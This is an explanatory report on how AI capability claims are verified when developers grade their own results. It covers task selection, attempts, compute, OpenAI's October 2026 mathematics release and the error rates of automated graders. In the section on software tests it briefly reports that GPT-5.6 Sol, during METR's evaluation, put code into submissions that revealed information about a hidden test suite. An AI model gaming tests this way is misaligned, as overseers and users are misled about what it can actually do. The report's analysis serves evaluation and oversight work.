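# Independent verification of AI capability and compute claims when the developer grades its own results

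## What a capability claim contains and what an outside check can mean

Companies that build AI systems regularly announce what a new system can do, such as how many programming tasks it completes, how well it does on an exam, or which open problems in mathematics it has solved. Such an announcement is a capability claim, a statement that a named system achieves a stated result on stated tasks under stated conditions. Many of these claims rest on tests that the developer ran and scored itself, sometimes with a system that nobody outside the company can use. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased model, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also supplied the estimate of how much computing they had taken.

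Independent verification means checking whether such a claim is true without relying on the developer's word. It has no settled procedure yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide by March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

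### The parts of a claim

A capability claim has seven parts: the system, the task list, the number of attempts, the compute (the amount of computation used), the grading rule, the cases left out, and the headline number, which results from the other six and is the only part most readers see.

A test from September 2026 shows how much a result depends on the test conditions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, picked for significance and difficulty. A solution counts only if the model writes it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once on each problem under a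 fixed budget, then kept trying the same problems with larger budgets and changes to the set-up.

| Part of the claim | Benchmark run | All attempts together |
|---|---|---|
| System | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, fixed set-up | Same model, varying set-ups |
| Task list | 68 Erdős problems | The same 68 |
| Attempts | One per problem | Several for most problems, in differing numbers |
| Compute | At most $300 and 72 hours per attempt, about $20,000 in all | Larger budgets per attempt, over $220,000 in all |
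| Grading rule | A Lean proof or disproof passes the checker | The same, in at least one attempt |
| Cases left out | None | None |
| Headline number | 2 of 68 (3%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

Both headline numbers are true, and one is two and a half times the other. The cost figures differ by much more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so someone who reported only those could truthfully say that each solution cost less than $1,400. Dividing the total spending by the five problems solved gives more than $44,000 per solution.

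The system behind a capability claim is often harder to specify than it looks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it on the public leaderboard LM Arena, though it differed substantially from the version Meta released. A harder case is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents the solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The system was a group of roughly 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work with tools and exchange messages). The model was still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. A different model then translated the proof into Lean. To repeat the experiment, an outsider would need to know all of this and have both versions of the model that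 ran the agents.

OpenAI reported the compute for that proof in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The agents wrote about 130 billion of them. Other claims measure compute in money, chip-hours (one chip-hour is one processor running for one hour), or hours of use of a commercial product. Converting one of these units into another requires more information about the model, the hardware and the prices.

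The task list and the excluded cases together determine the denominator, which is all the tasks attempted, including failures and cases the developer later dropped. The denominator is the easiest part of a claim to omit. When OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science in the summer of 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many other problems the company had spent the same amount on without solving them. The reported cost could also be read in two ways, which differ by a factor of ten. Willison took $2,000 as the cost of each result, whereas OpenAI's wording, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gives roughly $2,000 as the total token cost for "these problems".

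Leaving out a few tasks can also make a comparison unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and OpenAI scored o3-mini on 477, so the two percentages had different denominators.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns much of this into a checklist for developers' reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report should give the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If an AI model did the grading, the report should identify that model and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. The summary checklist has no separate line for compute. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy every line while describing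 a poor test.

### Graders, and why developers use their own

A grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an output counts as correct. A few lines of code can grade answers to multiple-choice questions, but grading a proof in ordinary prose or a research plan requires judgment, and expert judgment is scarce. According to RAND, an American research institute, the high cost and slow speed of expert grading constrain the testing of language models at scale, and older automatic scoring methods fail on open-ended tasks. Developers usually turn to automated graders. The more elaborate ones are AI models that receive the question, the output and often a reference answer or marking scheme, and return a verdict. RAND reports that existing AI judges show bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields.

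Developers nevertheless have ordinary reasons to rely on internal graders, meaning graders they build, run or control themselves. The most obvious is that AI systems now produce plausible answers far faster than people can check them, and plausibility is a poor guide to correctness. One small example is First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished problems that eleven research mathematicians set up in early 2026. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review.

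Speed is also an obstacle to outside checks. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on August 28, 2026, had the proof on September 5 and published it on September 8. No outside panel can work that quickly unless someone has arranged it in advance. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an unreleased model's outputs can show competitors what is coming, and in fields such as biology the test questions themselves may be hazardous. To protect confidential information, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement. Finally, outsiders can run an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

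### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" almost interchangeably, so an announcement that "outside experts evaluated the model" can suggest more than happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the three terms separately. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations operating them. Verification is narrower. It confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property, such as an evaluation result or a training compute figure, is true. In an audit, a qualified examiner methodically reviews evidence about an organization's activities, records, technology and claims so that others can be confident that its statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. The audits the paper proposes for developers of the most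 capable systems combine verification with evaluation and draw on deep, secure access to non-public information.

Suppose a developer says that its model solved 60% of a set of tasks. An outsider then buys access to the released model, writes new tasks of a similar kind and gets 45%. The outsider has carried out an evaluation and learned something about the model, but the result neither confirms nor refutes the 60%, because the tasks, the budget and perhaps the model version were different. To verify the 60%, somebody has to examine the original run's task list, its outputs and the verdicts on them. An auditor would also look at how the company decides which runs to publish, and whether its staff follow the procedure they describe.

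Brundage and colleagues grade audits of safety and security claims by four levels of assurance. Their vocabulary applies equally well to capability claims, as does what they call the completeness problem, the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and process. A verifier may find that every log the developer hands over is accurate and still not know whether the developer left out a run with a worse score.

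### Five questions about independence

Reporting schemes tend to treat independence as a single property. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for presenting test results, labels each score first-party, third-party or collaborative, and flags scores that only the model's developer has reported. The flag is a useful warning, but a developer may control some steps of a test and not others. It therefore helps to ask separately who chose the tasks, who holds the answers, who ran the system, who graded the outputs, and who decided what to leave out.

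A developer that chooses the tasks can favor the ones its system does well, even without meaning to. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Gear Live (2026) observed that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. In First Proof, by contrast, mathematicians wrote the problems and kept their own solutions encrypted.

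Who holds the answers to a test is a separate question from who wrote it. If a developer has the answers, they can end up in its training data or influence the many small adjustments it makes before a launch. OpenAI paid for the development of the original FrontierMath, an earlier mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and that the disclosure came only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. OpenAI's access means that the tasks were not held out, a term for test tasks whose questions and answers the developer has never had, though it does not prove misuse.

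Whoever runs the system controls the model version, the number of attempts, the budget and any help the model gets. At First Proof, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", and The Sociable notes that human mathematicians worked alongside the models although the rules barred human mathematical ideas. OpenAI also published its own count of the proofs with a high chance of being correct, drawing on feedback from experts. It gave the number as five in one statement and six in another, and by then mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

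Outsiders can grade the results while the developer controls the rest of the evaluation. When OpenAI tested a model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three former winners of the competition graded the proofs independently, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI ran the test itself.

When a test is only partly independent, the developer's choices can still affect the score. In an invented example, a university writes 200 chemistry problems and keeps the answers secret. A developer runs its unreleased model on them in its own data center, sets 40 problems aside as ambiguously worded, and sends the outputs for the other 160 to the university, where professors mark 120 as correct. The developer announces a score of 75% on problems "set and graded by independent experts". That description is accurate, but it omits that the developer ran the model and decided which problems to exclude.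 If the 40 problems were faulty, 75% is a fair figure. If the developer dropped them because the model had got them wrong, the model solved 120 of 200, or 60%. The professors cannot tell from marking the other 160 why the 40 were dropped.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that outside evaluators can face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them.

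### Why self-grading leaves outsiders unable to tell

A developer that grades its own results may well be right. It knows its system better than anyone and can often get better performance from it than an outsider can. It also risks being caught if it exaggerates, since customers and competitors will try the model after release. An outsider's score isn't automatically more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research finding that third-party tests often produced substantially lower scores than developers had reported, and that developers frequently used nonstandard prompting methods. Part of that gap may come from developers inflating their scores, and part from outsiders failing to get the best performance from the model.

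Accurate grading and lenient grading can produce the same reported score. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and its grader makes no mistakes, the reported score is 60%. If a model answers only 50% correctly, but its grader accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, the reported score is also 60%, because a fifth of the remaining 50% is 10%. A reader who has only the percentage cannot distinguish the two cases, even if they are certain that the developer is honest, because the developer may not know its grader's error rate either.

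Readers then fall back on what they think of the company, or of companies in general. Brundage and colleagues say that firms "grading their own homework" have a checkered record in many industries, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of the emissions tests on its diesel cars. Such cases are a reason to want checks, but they are little help in judging whether a particular score is right. Brundage and colleagues also say that a company's statements draw on inside access but are less credible because of its conflict of interest, and that outside assessors without such a conflict often lack the access.

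Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, on part of the October 2026 release. He said any claim that a single agent solved these problems in one go should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. The word "unverified" is fair, because an outsider needs either the model or OpenAI's records to check how the model arrived at the proofs. Sutherland's objection does not extend to the proofs themselves, which a mathematician can check without knowing where they came from.

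## From task list to headline: OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. The manuscripts are in openai/math, a public GitHub repository. OpenAI sorted them into 372 "result families" of related papers and presented them as full or partial solutions to open problems. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a major conjecture in theoretical computer science, and another proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Most news reports led with some version of "hundreds of open problems solved". That headline depended on several choices OpenAI made, starting with which problems to try.

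### The problems

The results came from an internal test. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, reports that AI developers first tested their models on problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once models could solve these, OpenAI built new test sets from unsolved problems in the hardest areas of research. OpenAI gave the unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

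OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the whole set was. A problem may be open because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone has tried. Epoch AI makes this point about Paul Erdős's problems, many of which attracted little attention and were eventually solved with modest effort. Solving a tenth of 4,000 problems would be a far greater achievement if they were famous than if they were obscure.

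It is also unclear whether people posed all the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model itself poses problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. The answer matters for any success rate. If a model fails at the problem it was given, proves a neighboring statement, and writes that up as the solution to an open question, the theorem may be new and correct, but the original problem is still unsolved, so the result should not count as a solved problem.

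### Attempts and selection

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi (2026), names the weaker Riemann result as one of the few exceptions. It also quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that the team found most of the results with the same method.

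None of this shows how many times OpenAI tried each problem. A developer could send one prompt to twenty separate agents, discard nineteen failures and publish the twentieth agent's proof, and still truthfully say that a single prompt to a single agent produced it. OpenAI has promised in its announcement to release statistics on how many problems it attempted, which is different from how many times it attempted each one.

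OpenAI then decided which outputs to publish. International Business Times Australia reports that the 722 manuscripts are the results the company judged significant enough. OpenAI must also have had some way of telling apparently correct proofs from failed ones, but its announcement does not mention an automated grader or describe who or what first judged correctness. Press reports on the repository do not describe a grader either. Mowshowitz points out that the model's reasoning shows it spending much of its effort on verification. This does not establish that an automated grader selected the manuscripts, because a model that checks its work while solving a problem is not necessarily the grader that decides which solutions count.

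### Write-up and publication

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" rather than polished papers. Their quality varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems, found it unintelligible, and said he would have thrown it out if he had received it as a journal editor.

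A theorem in a badly written paper may still be true, but it is harder to check, because an expert who cannot follow the argument can neither confirm it nor find a mistake in it. Many of the papers are also more than 100 pages long, which makes checking them harder.

A machine-checked proof in Lean largely avoids this problem, but the sources disagree about how much of the release has one. Infobae cites a repository figure of about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts only 127 of the solved problems, or 34% of 372. A company representative said OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. These figures may count different things (main results, problems, manuscripts) and may date from different days, since OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations.

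An overall percentage also hides differences between fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. That is a smaller share than the four in ten a reader would expect from the overall percentage.

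Press reports also differ on whether anyone outside OpenAI had vouched for the results. Engadget wrote that the company's new advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times Australia reported that the group had not endorsed the findings, though it said the batch contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions.

### Withdrawals and revisions

On October 7, less than 24 hours after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI attached a notice explaining the gap to each. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and replacing one obsolete citation.

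Two accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with detecting a significant mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit. The experts and the company may have found the mistake separately, though neither account says so. Either way, whatever checking OpenAI did before publication missed the error.

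The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, and withdrawals and revisions together to 2.4%. These figures include only problems noticed within a day, and some of the revisions may have been minor, so neither figure is an error rate. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, and an error in a widely used lemma could lead to more.

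Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find further errors. He thinks OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who called the single-agent claims unverified, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total. Mowshowitz argues that the checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more by now. That argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract many readers, but much weaker for an obscure 100-page paper that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI has read in full.

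### What an outsider can calculate

Dividing the 372 families by the 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list gives 9.3%. That would be the model's success rate if each family corresponded to exactly one problem and the model had solved that problem completely and correctly. None of these conditions is certain. A family groups related papers, about two on average, and may cover several problems. If every paper had settled a different problem, the rate would be 18%. But some families report only partial progress, which lowers the rate of full solutions.

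Up to about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems have no published result. The model presumably failed on most of them. But if OpenAI published only what it considered significant, the unpublished results may also include correct solutions that seemed too minor, and perhaps proofs whose correctness the company could not determine. Outsiders cannot tell these groups apart.

Another possible denominator is a list that OpenAI did not write. Mowshowitz cites a count by Proof of Atlas that the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. This is a better indication of the results' importance than the 9.3% figure, but it is not a success rate, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many of those 500 problems it gave to the model.

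OpenAI said that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful commercial product tier. If that average covers only the published results, it leaves out the computing used on failed attempts. As an illustration, if each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each result family. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a model may stop early on a problem it can't solve or spend far longer on it than on one it solves.

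### How selection changes a success rate

Even an honest developer can produce a misleading percentage by deciding after a test which tasks to report. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, 50 from each of 20 fields, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem. It should solve about 100 overall, an average of five per field, but by luck alone it will typically solve nine in its best field. A developer that reported only that field could announce an 18% success rate without misreporting any result. The gap between the reported rate and the overall rate would be wider if the model really were better at some fields than others.

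In the most extreme case, the developer reports only the problems that the model solved, so the reported success rate is 100%. Mathematicians can use the theorems regardless of the model's failures, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how likely the model is to solve the next one. OpenAI's October release is more informative because it included the total number of problems. The company gave no total when it announced ten results in the summer, as Willison noticed at the time.

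Epoch AI fixed the set of 68 problems in its Erdős benchmark before the test, so a model's failures are counted in its results. The set contains about a tenth of the Erdős problems unsolved at the time and is not a representative sample of them.

Repeated attempts can also raise a model's success rate. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. How much this raises the overall success rate depends on how *p* varies between problems. The table compares two hypothetical models that both solve 5% of problems on a single attempt. The first has a 5% chance on every problem, while the second has a 50% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest.

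| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once: 5% chance on every problem | Solved at least once: 50% chance on a tenth of problems, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |

A model reported to have "solved 40%" of problems might solve 40% on the first attempt, or only 5% on the first attempt and the rest after repeated attempts. When there are several attempts, someone also has to identify the correct one. This is fairly easy with a Lean proof, but otherwise it takes an expert or a reliable grader.

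Developers sometimes report the best of several attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* states that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. This is fine if the aim is to find a proof, but a result meant to measure how reliably a model finds proofs has to be reported with the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes another collection of open problems, states that Epoch runs each model four times per problem, allows a million tokens of output per run, and adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

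### The advisory group's recommendations

On September 29, a week before the release, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) set out what mathematicians wanted AI companies to disclose. It was published by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI consulted the panel about the release. After OpenAI announced that it had many results, without giving details, AGMAI asked the mathematical community for its views and received more than 600 replies.

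Under the recommendations, each result should come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Companies that release many results at once should also explain how they chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI disclosed in October |
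|---|---|
| Name of the model | No name, only that it was the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Prompts | Not published with the results, though Mowshowitz quotes one line |
| Summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries, for 372 result families |
| Time taken for each result | No times for individual problems |
| Estimated cost for each result | An average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
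| Formalization, or a clear statement of its status | Lean proofs for many results, with more to follow |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement; The New York Times reported that they came from OpenAI's test sets |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of roughly 4,000 attempted, without a list of failures or their difficulty |

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice, which is accurate but modest. It partly met the request for formalization, and the total of 4,000 is a real concession. But it disclosed little of what an outsider would need to reconstruct the test. The ten reasoning summaries cover at most 3% of the families, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it picked them.

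AGMAI also wanted companies to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with a procedure for recording revisions, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives. AGMAI's most basic request was that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI said in its announcement that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

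Sutherland's main objection is that OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He argues that open science requires publishing them. Mathematicians could use the list to see whether the failures were harder than the successes, and could later give the same problems to other models. One drawback is that anyone could train a future model on the list, but the problems are open and most are presumably in the literature already. The press accounts report no direct reply from OpenAI to this objection.

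OpenAI has partly answered his other objection, that nobody can replicate the single-prompt results without the model. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. Dan Roberts, who leads research at the company, said OpenAI would keep updating the repository with new formalizations and any corrections it found.

OpenAI also promised to act on feedback and update its standards for future disclosures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in its next large announcement, on October 26, the company released the model's output for only two of three new results. The third result is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof from the public while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

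## How automated graders score outputs and how they go wrong

A grader decides which outputs a developer may count as correct, so its mistakes affect the reported score. OpenAI has not said what separated the apparently correct proofs from the failed ones in its October release. Most of the automated graders that developers and researchers have described are of five kinds, and all of them can pass an incorrect output (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). Counting these errors requires a reference verdict for each output, which is the best available judgment of whether it is correct and usually comes from human experts.

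| Grader | What goes in | What comes out | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A final answer and a reference answer | Match or no match | Rejects a correct answer in an unfamiliar form; accepts a correct answer with faulty reasoning behind it |
| Software tests | A program and a set of tests | Pass or fail on each test | Accepts a program that fails in cases the tests omit |
| Model with a rubric | A task, an output and a list of criteria | Yes or no on each criterion, then a total score | Reads criteria too literally or too generously |
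| Model comparing outputs | A task and two outputs | The better output, or a tie | Prefers an output for its position, length or origin |
| Model reading a proof | A problem and a proof, sometimes with a reference solution and marking scheme | A grade, or pass or fail | Accepts a plausible proof with a gap in it |

### Matching answers and running tests

A rule-based answer matcher can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written differently from the reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark PHYBench. The problem asks for the tension in a rope around three identical balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 shows that the two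 are equal. PHYBench's grader scores an answer by how much its written form differs from the reference, and it gave this one zero.

Grading errors can lower a score drastically. Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues examined 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the original graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They attributed 95 of these failures to the grader, 143 to a faulty question or reference answer, and only 12 to the model. Two benchmarks with purely rule-based matchers accounted for 88 of the 95 grader errors. Replacing the grader and removing 13 faulty questions raised the model's PHYBench score from 26.5% to 90.2%. The physicists checked only rejected answers on these four benchmarks, so they could find false rejections but not false acceptances.

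An AI model can do the matching instead, and usually recognizes equivalent expressions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Google, reports that such a grader was 98.9% accurate on correct answers to Olympiad problems, but this figure does not cover incorrect answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did not use an AI judge for *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, because it would have been another source of error. They gave every constant in a problem a value, so that the answer was a number a simple program could check. Even so, two of their questions did not specify a convention, and the answer key had to allow more than one result.

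Answer matchers do not examine the reasoning behind an answer. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. Matching answers is enough if a developer claims only that its model gets the right answers, but it is a grading error if the developer claims that the model derives results, because somebody has to read the derivations to verify that.

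Software tests are similar, but the grader runs the output instead of comparing it with a stored answer. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, so a program may pass every test and still fail on other inputs. A model may also learn what the tests contain and write a program that passes them without doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from METR, an organization that tests AI models before release. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite.

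### Rubrics and comparisons

Many tasks have no single right answer, so some benchmarks grade responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. PaperBench used a rubric judge to grade replications of research papers, and the format has since become common. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes a later example, HealthBench, which tests medical chatbots with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the benchmark combines these verdicts using weights that the judge does not see. Some criteria are negative, so a response loses points for meeting them. Pombal and colleagues tried five large models as judges. All scored above 0.6 on HealthBench's own test of graders, where a perfect grader would score 1, and HealthBench's developers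 regard that as solid performance.

Agreement on single criteria can be much higher. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that its automated judge gave the same verdict as human experts on 96.2% of criteria, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The judge wrongly rejected work when it required a particular wording or read the code of an interactive product without running it. Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a task had 20 criteria and the disagreements were independent, a judge with 96.2% agreement would match a human on all 20 less than half the time, while two humans would match 96% of the time.

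An automated judge can also score outputs too high overall. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that an automated judge gave scores that averaged 6.4 percentage points higher than people's. The judge's score was within ten points of the human score in 40% of cases. Pairs of human graders were that close in 47% of cases, so much of the disagreement comes from the subjectivity of the task.

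An automated judge can compare two outputs and pick the better one instead of scoring each separately. OpenAI tested such a judge in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic work tasks. Experts in each occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work, spending more than an hour on the average comparison, and OpenAI trained a model to imitate them. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is small, but random guessing would match an expert about half the time if ties are rare. OpenAI based its headline results on the experts' rankings and called the automated grader experimental.

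Comparison has known biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that AI judges favor longer responses and that the order of two responses can change the ranking. Evaluators can address the order effect by running each comparison twice with the order reversed, as Pombal and colleagues did. A more basic limitation is that the better of two outputs may still be wrong. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes a test on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in which each model produced 32 solutions to a problem and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Human graders gave none of the solutions selected by xAI's Grok 4 more than three points out of seven.

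### Reading proofs

The material a grader receives makes a large difference to how it grades proofs written in ordinary prose. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each error corresponded to a deduction in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics competitions. Human experts graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7. AI models then graded them, either with the problem, the reference solution and the marking scheme or with the problem alone.

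Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two graders always give the same grade and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The experts scored 0.76 with each other. The models they compared on these solutions all scored below 0.70 with the full set of documents, and the best scored only 0.53 without them, because a grader without the documents has to work out a correct solution before it can judge another. A grader of solutions to open problems always has to do this, since nobody has a reference solution yet.

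The largest of these tests, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026), used 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. The experts passed 67.7%. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. A more detailed rubric barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Judges also tended to be too generous in combinatorics and too strict in complex analysis, where some required more detail than experts do. GPT-5.2 Pro is well behind the best models of late 2026, so 38% is not an estimate for current graders.

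Making a grader stricter does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an AI-assisted pipeline for grading answers to research-level questions in computational mathematics. On written proofs, the pipeline reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, and overall agreement with the reference verdicts did not improve. On code submitted as part of a proof, it reduced both kinds of error across the models as a whole.

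### Why agreement misleads when successes are rare

Developers often describe a grader's quality by how often it agrees with people. That rate is weak evidence for a claim if most outputs are wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 50 of them are correct. A grader that rejected every output would be right 95% of the time. A grader that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect outputs would accept, on average, 47.5 of the 50 correct outputs and 47.5 of the 950 incorrect ones. Half of the outputs it accepts would be wrong, and the developer would report 95 successes when there were 50.

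Two other measures are more informative. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts, here 5%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 50%. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct, *s* the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies the formula to the same grader, with *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, as successes become rarer.

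| Outputs that are correct | Outputs the grader accepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |

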